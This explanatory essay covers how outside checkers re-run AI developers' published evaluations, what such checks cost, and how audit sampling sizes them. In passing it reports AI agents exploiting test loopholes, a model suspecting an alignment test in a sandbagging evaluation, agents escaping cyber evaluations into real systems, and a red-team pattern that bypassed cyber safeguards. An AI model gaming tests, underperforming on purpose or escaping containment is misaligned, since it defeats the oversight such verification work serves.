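# Re-running a sample of AI developers' evaluations to verify their reported results

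## What re-running a developer's evaluation means

An AI evaluation is a test that measures what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. Developers, the companies that build the models, run many of these tests themselves and publish the scores, often in a long document called a system card. Re-running an evaluation means repeating the developer's test, matching its method as closely as possible, and comparing the new score with the published one. The checker is the outside person or body that does this, such as an auditor, a government institute or a regulator. A developer may publish dozens of scores for one model, and a checker on a limited budget can repeat only some of the tests. The checker therefore has to repeat each test well enough that a difference in scores is informative, and choose a sample that supports a judgement about the scores left unchecked.

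### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 200 programming problems, called the tasks. The test uses one snapshot, a fixed version of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). The product name that customers see may refer to different weights a month later. Software called the harness sends each problem to the model with instructions, provides any tools the test allows, such as a terminal for running code, then collects and scores the answers. The scoring rule defines what counts as correct, which in this case is code that passes a set of hidden checks. If 130 of the 200 answers pass, the developer reports a score of 65%. This is one reported result, meaning one score or finding that a developer states for one model on one evaluation.

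Many tests have no such clean answer. If the task is to write a laboratory plan, for example, a human expert or a second model grades the answer against a rubric. Even in the programming test, the developer can allow one attempt at each problem or ten, word the instructions in different ways, and change the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers. A score depends on all these choices as well as the model, so a checker who knows only the names of the model and the test can't reproduce it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable ("frontier") models, wrote in an August 2025 report on outside assessments that repeating a test may require a near-identical model version and full documentation, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics. It acknowledged that this is often hard to achieve.

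### Why developers test their own models, and why readers doubt the scores

Developers have the model before anyone else, and their own safety policies call for scores before release. Some tests also need resources that few outsiders have. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it estimated the worst a malicious user could do with the model by retraining copies to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that no outside group repeated this work because the infrastructure and expertise are not commonly available outside the major AI companies.

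The company with the most to gain from a score usually produces it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* described the developer as both creator and primary assessor of its technology. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work, given how that has gone in other industries. They add that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, points out that disclosure practices also differ between evaluators.

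Developers may be tempted to overstate some scores and understate others. A high score on a capability benchmark, such as the programming test, attracts customers and investors. A low score is more convenient on a dangerous-capability test, which measures, for instance, how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers' safety frameworks typically set a capability threshold, and a model that crosses it must have further safeguards and a further risk assessment before the company can proceed. The checker should therefore worry if a re-run scores below the published result on a capability benchmark or above it on a dangerous-capability test.

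A developer can distort a score upward or downward without reporting a false number. To raise it, the developer might run the programming test five times and publish the highest score as if it were the only one. The highest score is partly luck, so a re-run will tend to score lower. To lower it, the developer can limit elicitation, the effort and technique used to draw out a model's best performance. Suppose the threshold on a virology test is 50%, and the developer reports 44% after allowing the model one attempt at each task. With ten attempts and better instructions, the same model might reach 60%. A faithful re-run also allows only one attempt, so it will give about 44% again.

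That second case shows the limit of what a re-run is for. From here on, a misreport means a reported result that differs materially from what the stated method yields, whether through error or intent. A difference is material if it is large or important enough to change a decision that rests on the result. By that definition, the 44% is not a misreport. It may still be a poor guide to how dangerous the model is, but finding out whether it is takes a different kind of check.

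### Four kinds of check

Reading the method is the check that takes the least work. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its retraining experiments "rather than repeat similar work". Over several weeks, it shared details of the procedure and the rollouts (records of what the model did on each task), and it changed the final procedure in response to the assessors' recommendations. A reviewer can notice that one attempt per task is too few, but the Frontier Model Forum says methodology reviews can't catch implementation errors that only show up when someone runs the test.

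A checker can also re-score stored outputs without access to the model. The developer hands over the 200 programs its model wrote, and the checker runs the hidden checks on them again and counts the passes. This catches a faulty scoring script or a lenient grader, but the checker still has to trust that the programs came from the model in question and that the developer didn't leave out other runs. The gpt-oss assessors could have done such a check with the shared rollouts, but OpenAI's account mentions only recommendations on the method and the evaluations, not a second scoring.

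In a re-run, the checker gives the model the tasks again and produces new outputs. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a developer reports that a model falls narrowly below a danger threshold for autonomous AI research, and the checker repeats the tests behind that result. A re-run tests the model snapshot, the tasks, the harness and the scoring rule together, so it can expose a fault in any of them, unless the fault is in developer software that the checker reused.

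Finally, the checker can run a fresh test of the same property instead of using the developer's method. Before the release of GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early access to the model. METR, a Californian non-profit, measured the model's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans), and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied its Virology Capabilities Test. A fresh test is the check most likely to reveal that 44% should have been 60%, but it is a weak way to catch a misreport, because the developer can always answer that the two tests measure different things.

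The Frontier Model Forum mainly distinguishes between confirmation and robustness. Confirmation examines how the developer carried out its assessments and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, while robustness applies methods the developer did not use. Reading the method and re-running the test both fall under confirmation, and running a new test falls under robustness. The Forum does not list re-scoring separately, but it clearly belongs under confirmation.

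The Forum calls a re-run "replication testing" and defines it as re-executing key evaluations to confirm that results are reproducible and accurate. Where risks are high and resources allow, assessors might repeat whole suites of tests with identical prompts and scoring. More commonly, the Forum says, they pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. Re-runs often reveal errors in the original implementation, hidden bias in the scoring, or a model whose answers shift with small changes in the prompt. The Forum also notes that re-runs take time and computing and risk exposing company secrets, that developers can't safely share some infrastructure, and that frontier models don't give the same output every time.

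This is the developers' own description of outside checking. The Forum presents it as a set of approaches that members use or are considering, not as an agreed standard. The passage on replication gives no real example. The description is better evidence of what developers consider reasonable than of how often anyone replicates an evaluation.

### Re-runs in a proposed system of audits

Brundage and colleagues go further and propose regularly auditing frontier developers, partly by re-running their evaluations. Their January 2026 paper has several dozen contributors, led by Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. It gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

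| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Main technical checks | Feasible when (as judged in January 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Auditor's own private tests; limited red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Re-runs of a sample of internal evaluations; deeper red-teaming; checks that the audited model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 |
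| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Continuous monitoring of models, deployments and computing use | Possibly early 2027, given investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Verification of hardware; unannounced inspections; separate audit teams | Possibly late 2027, given investment |

Fresh tests come in at the lowest level and re-runs only at the next one because re-runs require more access. An auditor can run private tests with little more than a connection to the model, but repeating the developer's test requires the developer's prompts, software and settings. At AAL-2 the auditor also sees samples of testing logs, internal safety documents and records of decisions, and can interview staff. The million-dollar cost estimate covers all of that, so dividing it by the number of re-runs doesn't give the price of one.

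At AAL-2, auditors "reproduce a sample of internal evaluations to verify they were conducted as described". The description of the level doesn't specify the sample's size or how to select it. Brundage and colleagues expect audits of this kind to catch negligence, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, and cherry-picking of favourable results. They say such audits would miss problems in systems outside the sample, long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud. Auditors at this level assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

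Those are large assumptions. An auditor who draws the sample at random from a complete list has a reason to treat it as representative, but no sampling method helps if the developer supplies a different model for the re-runs. In the paper's example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditor claims to have "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations" without saying how many. An auditor who repeated 12 of 80 evaluations should give both numbers.

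AAL-1 is the authors' recommended floor for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### Where practice stands in late 2026

Developers and lawmakers made several commitments to outside scrutiny in 2026. None of them, as announced, requires anyone to re-run a published result.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on frontier companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, these embedded evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess alignment, which is whether a model acts as its developer intends. Sam Altman said OpenAI would offer similar access. On 18 September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects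 to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the work as evaluation, red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, and says many details are still open. For now, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that more than 100 researchers signed a letter the same day asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies.

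The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September commits its signatories to having an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their safety controls work. Business Standard noted that the accord does not specify a single testing method.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November and, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported, linked the agreements to the Accord. Under the terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's work is the closest to re-running evaluations. It will receive OpenAI's alignment evaluations, relevant results, selected models and computing power, which are most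 of what a re-run needs. But its task is to judge the quality and coverage of those evaluations, which it could do without re-running any of them.

Critics said that the terms fall short of employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that assessors can't see OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment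 exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. For re-runs, the limit on conversations matters more than the lack of access to messages, because the quickest way to find out why a repeated test doesn't match the published score is to ask the engineer who first ran it.

From 2028, an Illinois law will require some AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models on more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and the comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

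The audit provisions of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* don't mention re-runs, but they could be read to allow them. Developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, in a machine-readable format meant to "facilitate verification of model claims". The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section and has a right to all materials reasonably necessary to do so. An auditor could argue that checking whether a published risk score is false includes repeating the test, but could also sign off after only reading the documents and finding them in order.

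### A developer with 80 results

Suppose a developer releases a model with 80 reported results, and a checker has the time and money to re-run 12 of them. Some of the results come from capability benchmarks, where the checker would look for inflated scores, and others come from dangerous-capability tests, where the checker would look for scores that are too low. The 80 results are the sampling frame, the full list from which the checker draws, so the checker cannot select a test that the developer ran but did not report.

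A checker who repeats 12 of 80 results covers 15% of them and must base any conclusion about the other 68 on those 12. If only one of the 80 is misreported and the checker picks the 12 at random, there is an 85% chance that the sample won't include it.

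## Which evaluations an outside checker can re-run

If a checker draws 12 results from a list of 80, some will take an afternoon to repeat, while others will describe events that happened only once. The table lists the main kinds of evaluation in rough order of how hard they are to re-run. The checker also needs access to the model snapshot that the developer tested for every re-run.

| Kind of evaluation | What else the checker needs | Main costs | What the checker can't repeat |
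| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public questions with automatic scoring | Exact prompts and settings | Model fees; hours of work | Very little |
| Private questions | The questions and answers, or someone trusted to run them | Model fees; security and legal agreements | A clean test, once the questions leak |
| Answers graded by another model | The grading model's version and its rubric | Fees for two models | Grading by a model that its maker has withdrawn |
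| Agent tasks in software containers | Harness, container files, tools, spending limits | Tens to tens of thousands of dollars; days of set-up | Tasks on live websites that have since changed |
| Simulated network attacks | The simulated network; a model without cyber safeguards | Large model fees; isolation; security specialists | Runs that relied on the open internet |
| Expert red-teaming | Records of attacks; the safeguards in place at the time | Scarce experts' time | The search that led to an attack |
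| Trials with human novices | Full protocol, participants, often a laboratory | Months; pay for participants | The same people as novices |
| Analysis of model internals | Weights or internal readings; analysis code | Staff time under tight security | Very little, given access |
| Statistics from training or internal use | Raw logs and the counting rule | Staff time | The events themselves |

### Question sets and graded answers

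Volunteers already re-run public tests routinely for Inspect Evals, an open collection of more than 70 evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, created it with two partner organisations. When volunteers add a test, they run it on frontier models and compare the scores with published ones. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports that volunteers use the full dataset when they can afford it, but often use a random subset, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. Mismatches are fairly common because authors leave out details such as the temperature setting. A page of settings from the developer may be enough to prevent these mismatches.

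If a second model grades the answers, the checker has to use the same version of that model, or a difference in scores might come from the grader. Human grading is slower. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe First Proof, a project in which thirty referees reviewed 39 mathematical proofs by AI systems, with two or three referees for each proof. Organisers must repeat that effort for every new system, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out. A checker who re-runs such a test also needs referees, because the re-run produces new proofs.

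### Agent tasks

In an agent evaluation, the model uses tools and works through many steps, often inside a software container, a sealed package that gives every attempt the same files and programs. Companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text, and one attempt can use hundreds of thousands of tokens.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 per attempt, but the cost of an evaluation varied widely between benchmarks. It averaged $13 on the cheapest, a set of data-analysis tasks, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing. The team left one expensive model out of the Online Mind2Web evaluations because they estimated that running it would cost about $20,000.

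The harness also affects the cost. On the same web-browsing benchmark, one pairing of model and harness cost $171 and another $1,577, with scores only two percentage points apart. A checker can't switch to a cheaper harness, because the test would then no longer be a re-run. Labour is a further cost, in addition to model fees. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for the purpose, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and running the tasks one after another could take several more weeks.

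Later figures are mostly higher. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent across a selection of the same leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800 in fees. A single run of GAIA, a test of web research and reasoning, can cost $2,829 on a frontier model, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). *ExploitBench* (2026) tests whether agents can exploit a software flaw as well as trigger it. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report that several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate on that benchmark, not counting the engineers' work.

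The research organisation Epoch AI has published unusually detailed costs for a test of this size. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof, and gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then gave the model more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

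Epoch AI's test, though not run by a developer, is close to the best case for repeating an expensive result. The harness and problems are public. The containers have no internet connection and hold an offline library of mathematics papers, so nothing in the environment changes between runs. The obstacles are the expense and access to the model, since Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of Astra that a checker would have to get from OpenAI. The test will also become less reliable for future models, which may have seen the answers in training. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, according to the benchmark's results page (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch AI noted there that no model it had evaluated had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, before any of the solutions. Re-running one of those models is therefore still a fair test.

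### Simulated network attacks

Some cyber evaluations place an agent in a cyber range, a simulated computer network that it tries to break into. The agent's score depends heavily on how many tokens it can use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in AISI's ranges improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the largest budget. A checker limited to the smaller budget will probably get a lower score even if the developer reported its result accurately. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluation reports state the number of turns, tokens and attempts, as well as the time and cost.

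A spending limit can also determine what counts as a failure. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, stopped any agent that exceeded its budget for a task and marked the task as failed. Its published costs include model fees and paid lookups but not servers, storage or the time analysts spent reviewing results, so a checker should treat such figures as a minimum.

### Expert red-teaming

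Red-teaming claims are much easier to check when experts report an attack that works, because a checker can replay it. For instance, AISI's red-teamers found a single pattern that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically. A checker with that harness and access to the original safeguards could confirm the finding, but the attack might fail on a patched model.

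If a developer reports that experts looked for a successful attack and found none, the checker has no attack to replay. The checker can hire a second team, but that is a new test, so a successful attack wouldn't show that the first team misreported its results. If the second team also found none, that would only modestly support the original claim.

### Trials with human novices

Developers also want to know whether a model helps an untrained person do something dangerous. The largest public laboratory trial of this, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), shows why a checker can't simply re-run such a study. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five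 harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The trial took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a combined total of roughly 22,600 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, paying participants in a repeat would cost about $450,000, not counting the laboratory, materials and staff. The researchers also needed approval from an ethics board, safety training for everyone, and a procedure for assessing samples without knowing which group they came from. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session.

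By then, newer models were available. The models had changed even during the trial, when participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. A checker who began a repeat when a developer published its results would still be collecting data when the next models came out. The checker would also need new participants, since the original ones are no longer novices.

Even an exact repeat of the trial could easily reach a different conclusion by chance. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The researchers later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

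Most public human trials have been less demanding, asking people to plan an experiment in writing or look up information. A checker could repeat one of these much faster with new volunteers, but it would provide less evidence of what a novice can do at a laboratory bench.

### Internals and records

A developer might report that certain patterns in its model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, show that the model recognises when it is being tested. If the weights are public, an outsider with the analysis code and the test prompts can repeat the calculation. If the model is closed, the developer has to give the checker access to the weights, its most valuable asset, so the checker may have to work on the developer's premises. This kind of result is near the bottom of the table because of the access it requires, though the calculation itself may take little compute.

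A checker can't re-run the events behind statistics from training, but can recount them from the records. For example, a developer might report that its model tried to cheat in 0.2% of a million training exercises. Training the model again would be very expensive and would produce a different model with a different history. Instead, the checker can review a random sample of 5,000 exercises, which should contain about ten attempts to cheat if the figure is right. The same approach works for figures on how staff use a model internally, provided the company kept the records and hands over all of them.

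### What to do when a re-run is impossible

Re-scoring stored transcripts is the most widely useful of several substitutes for a re-run, which also include recounting. The developer first gives the checker a list of every attempt, including those that crashed or that staff abandoned. The checker draws a random sample only after the list is final, so that nobody can alter the chosen transcripts in advance. The checker then scores them without seeing the developer's scores and compares the two sets task by task, because comparing only the totals would miss errors that cancel out.

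Re-scoring can catch faults that a re-run would repeat. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. People then read the transcripts and found that some successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A second run with the same automatic scoring would probably have given about 13 hours again. Kapoor and colleagues threw out their results from a harness for a customer-service benchmark after an automated search of the transcripts showed that the harness's example answers included real test items. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue more generally in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a record of passes and failures can hide shortcuts and dangerous actions.

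The transcripts have to be complete for this to work, and Chen and colleagues note that frontier companies now release summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the raw text. What a summary leaves out can matter, because the reasoning can show a checker things that the answers don't. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test if a high score might lead to restrictions. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test.

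For a human trial, the checker can re-analyse the raw data. With the trial by Hong and colleagues, the checker can first compare the preregistered plan with the published analysis, then run the researchers' public code on the participants' records to check whether it reproduces the published numbers. The checker can then change the debatable choices. For example, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the trial, though before they knew who was in which group. A checker with the laboratory measurements could recount the successes at the original mark. Re-analysis can't reveal a contaminated sample or a participant who secretly used a chatbot.

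Repeating a subset of the tasks saves money, but a purely random subset can be a poor choice when the score is very low. Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems in the scored run. If a checker picked ten problems at random, at a maximum cost of $3,000, there would be a 73% chance that the sample included neither of those two. Repeating just those two would cost at most $600, and Astra solved both in every attempt Epoch AI made. Repeating them would test whether the developer had overstated the score, but the checker would also have to repeat some of the failures to test whether the score was understated.

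The checker can also watch the developer run the test, which suits closed models and equipment that can't leave the building. On the day, the checker chooses the tasks and records a digital fingerprint of the model file to compare with that of the released model. The developer's staff start the test from a clean copy of the code while the checker watches, and the checker copies the outputs before anyone scores them. This gives better evidence of where the outputs came from than an old transcript does. But the developer still controls the machines, and a checker who doesn't understand the code may miss flaws in a test that runs without errors.

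### Private questions and dangerous material

A private test set loses its value if developers can train on it, and testing a model that runs on a company's servers sends the questions to that company. To guard against this, SecureBio, whose virology test appeared among the outside checks of GPT-5, runs its private tests on developers' behalf, withholds the solutions, and reports only overall scores so that developers can't work on particular questions. It also keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with no one and checks whether models do noticeably worse on it, which would suggest that the other questions have leaked.

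These precautions make the results harder for anyone else to check. An auditor who receives only an overall score can't re-score individual answers, and giving the auditor the full test creates another way for it to leak. The simplest solution is for the test's owner to re-run it, but the auditor then has to trust the owner. Abbas and colleagues found no standard way of getting access to private test sets and called for a central, trusted arrangement.

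Biology questions can be dangerous as well as secret. SecureBio removes hazardous details from its public reports, and says that developers cannot use these redactions to hide bad results. The checker also needs a version of the model without safety filters, because the public version may refuse a question about a pathogen, which lowers the score without showing that the model lacks the knowledge. SecureBio asks for such versions, but a developer has good reason to give them to very few people.

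Running a cyber evaluation can itself do harm. In mid-2026, agents from more than one developer got out of cyber evaluations and reached real organisations' systems. Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations, as it explained in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A checker who had planned a re-run during the halt might have had to wait or rely on old transcripts. The incidents also give developers a fair reason to require strict isolation before they hand over a capable model with its safeguards off. Isolation raises the checker's costs and can change the test. If the original agent had internet access, a re-run in a sealed network may produce a different score.

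### Whether cheap re-runs miss the claims that matter most

The results that are easiest to repeat often matter least for safety. Hong and colleagues note that frontier models already beat experts on some written biology tests, yet access to such models did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the laboratory work. A checker could confirm every written score and still know little about whether the model helps someone make a virus.

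A cheap test can be enough to support a safety claim when models do badly on it. A developer may argue that a model that fails written questions about laboratory work can't guide a novice through it, and skip the human trial. Re-running the questions then checks the evidence for the safety claim. The developer's argument is much weaker now that models score above experts on such questions, because a high score can't rule out the danger.

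Re-running the evaluations that are easy to repeat also gives some evidence of the developer's general care and honesty, since a sloppy evaluation team will probably make mistakes in both these and the harder ones. But a developer knows which results outsiders can easily repeat, and can be scrupulous about those while being less careful or honest about the rest.

It is better to use the substitutes on the expensive results, even though each leaves something for the checker to take on trust. That requires a checker who doesn't measure success by the number of results repeated. One run on the Erdős problems costs as much as more than 40 web-browsing evaluations at the average cost, and repeating the web-browsing evaluations would look more thorough in a summary. Reporting coverage separately for each kind of evaluation would make the choice visible. For example, "12 of 50 question sets and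 none of the three human trials" is much more informative than "12 of 80".

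## How many results to check: audit sampling and materiality

An auditor may sign an opinion on a million invoices after examining fewer than a hundred. Many of the rules accountants have worked out for doing this also apply to a checker who has 80 reported results and can re-run 12. Auditors call a re-run "reperformance". *AS 1105*, a standard from the board that oversees auditors of US-listed companies (the PCAOB), defines it as independently carrying out a procedure that the company's staff carried out first.

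The PCAOB's rules on sampling are in *AS 2315*. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). The UK edition of the sampling standard is the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025). IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international standards, proposed revisions to three of them in August, but not to the sampling standard.

### Tolerable misstatement and sampling risk

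Tolerable misstatement is the largest error an account can contain without making the company's financial statements materially wrong. In an example from the PCAOB, the auditor sets it at $50,000 for an account of $1 million. If the sample points to a total error of about $10,000, the auditor can be reasonably confident that the true error is below the limit. An estimate close to $50,000 would not justify that confidence, because a different sample could easily have produced an estimate above the limit.

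For items that are either right or wrong, such as whether a manager approved a payment, auditors set a tolerable rate, the highest share of failures they will accept. A checker can do the same for misreports. Suppose the checker decides that four misreports among the 80 results, or 5%, would be too many.

Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor would have reached a different conclusion by examining every item. The auditor might accept an account that is materially wrong or reject one that is sound. The standards treat wrongly accepting an account as the more serious mistake, because wrongly rejecting one usually leads to further work that corrects the error. That reasoning applies to a checker only if they investigate a mismatch before announcing it.

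Auditors can also make mistakes unrelated to sampling, such as failing to recognise an error in a document they have examined. The calculations below exclude such mistakes by assuming that re-running a misreported result always exposes the misreport.

### The chance of drawing a misreport

Let N be the number of reported results, k the number of misreports among them, and n the number the checker re-runs. The checker can choose n results from N in C(N, n) different ways, where C stands for the number of combinations. Of those samples, C(N−k, n) contain no misreport. If every sample is equally likely, the chance of drawing at least one misreport is:

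1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose four of 80 results are misreported and a checker re-runs 12 of the 80, chosen at random. The checker does not re-run the other 68, so the probability of missing the first misreport is 68/80. If the checker misses it, the probability of missing the second is 67/79, followed by 66/78 for the third and 65/77 for the fourth. Multiplying these gives a 51% chance of missing all four and a 49% chance of re-running at least one.

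| Misreports among 80 results | Chance that 12 random re-runs include at least one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 76 |
| 2 | 28% | 62 |
| 4 | 49% | 42 |
| 8 | 74% | 24 |

If 5% of the items on a very long list are wrong, each randomly chosen item has a 95% chance of being correct, and the chance of drawing 59 correct items in a row is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5%. An auditor who finds no errors in 59 randomly chosen items can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the whole list is wrong. In the PCAOB's example, which uses 60 items, an auditor who finds two or more failures may conclude that the risk of the overall failure rate exceeding 5% is unacceptably high.

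The length of the list has almost no effect on the number of items needed unless the list is very short. A list of 80 requires 42 items instead of 59, but that is still more than half the list. An auditor with a million invoices gets the same confidence by checking 59 of them.

The formula also shows how much a checker can claim after 12 re-runs that find no misreports. If the list contained 17 misreports, the chance of drawing none of them would be about 4%, so the checker can rule out 17 or more with 95% confidence. With 16, the chance is just over 5%, so the checker can't rule out, at that level of confidence, that a fifth of the published results are misreports.

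### When a drawn result fails or can't be re-run

Auditors project the errors they find in a sample onto the whole list, so if one of the 12 re-runs exposes a misreport, the checker's best estimate is that six or seven of the 80 results are misreports. The FRC's ISA 530 lets an auditor treat an error as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that it does not affect the rest of the list. The checker can apply the same test if the developer says, as it probably will, that the misreport was a one-off.

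The auditor also has to find the cause of the errors. If several errors share a feature, such as a product line or a period, the auditor may examine every item with that feature. For a checker, the shared feature might be a scoring script. If the script marked wrong answers as correct in one test, the checker should re-score every other test that used it, including those outside the sample.

Sometimes the checker can't re-run a sampled evaluation, perhaps because the developer has deleted the model snapshot. Replacing that evaluation with another would be a mistake, because a developer could then keep an awkward result out of the sample by losing the files. Under ISA 530, an auditor who can't examine a sampled item, even by a suitable alternative procedure, must count it as an error. A checker could likewise try a substitute for the re-run, such as re-scoring stored transcripts, and count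 the result as an error if no substitute is possible.

### The audit risk model

Auditors rarely rely on a sample alone. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk of giving a wrong opinion on financial statements that contain a material error. It has three components, which auditors often multiply together:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how susceptible an item is to material error before the company applies any checks. Control risk is the risk that the company's checks fail to prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor also misses it. If inherent risk and control risk are low, the auditor can accept a higher detection risk and examine fewer items.

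An appendix to AS 2315 divides detection risk into the risk that the sample misses the error and the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it. Suppose the checker wants an overall risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%, the worst case. The developer has a second engineer repeat every test before publication, which the checker thinks would catch half of any misreports. The checker also reads the methods and transcripts, and expects to catch half of the remainder. The checker can then accept a 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 20%, chance that the sample misses every remaining misreport. With four misreports among 80 results, that takes 26 re-runs, compared with 42 if the sample alone had to reduce the risk to 5%.

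Twelve re-runs miss all four misreports 51% of the time. The developer's controls and the checker's other work would together have to catch more than nine in ten misreports to bring the overall risk down to 5%. Few checkers could defend assuming this about a developer they had just begun to examine.

The PCAOB cautions that the model is not a formula covering every factor, and its inputs are judgements. An auditor who wants to set control risk below the maximum has to test the controls first. A checker could do this by picking some published scores and looking for records of the second engineer's runs. Multiplying the risks also assumes they are independent, which they may not be. A manager who wanted to publish a false score could both overrule the second engineer and alter the transcripts.

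### Monetary unit sampling and what could replace money

A simple random draw gives a small invoice the same chance of selection as a large one. Monetary unit sampling avoids this by having the auditor draw individual dollars at random and examine the items that contain them. The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer, who began studying statistical sampling for the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells in the late 1950s. He wanted a sound way to interpret samples with no errors. The usual margin of error depends on how much the errors in the sample vary, so a sample with no errors gives a margin of zero, as if the auditor had examined everything.

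A small set of accounts in the chapter can illustrate the draw. Its five items are recorded at $300, $800, $600, $200 and $100, totaling $2,000. To draw four dollars, the auditor picks a random starting point within the first $500 and then takes every 500th dollar. The $800 and $600 items are larger than the $500 interval, so the auditor always examines them. The $300 item has a 60% chance of selection, the $200 item 40% and the $100 item 20%. The $100 item has the smallest chance even though it is entirely false in the chapter's example. Auditors can accept this because the error can't exceed $100.

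This reasoning assumes that errors are overstatements. Understating an item makes it less likely to be selected, and an item recorded at zero can't be selected at all, so auditors examine zero-value items separately. A checker should therefore not weight results by score as auditors weight items by monetary value, because understated results on dangerous-capability tests would be less likely to be selected.

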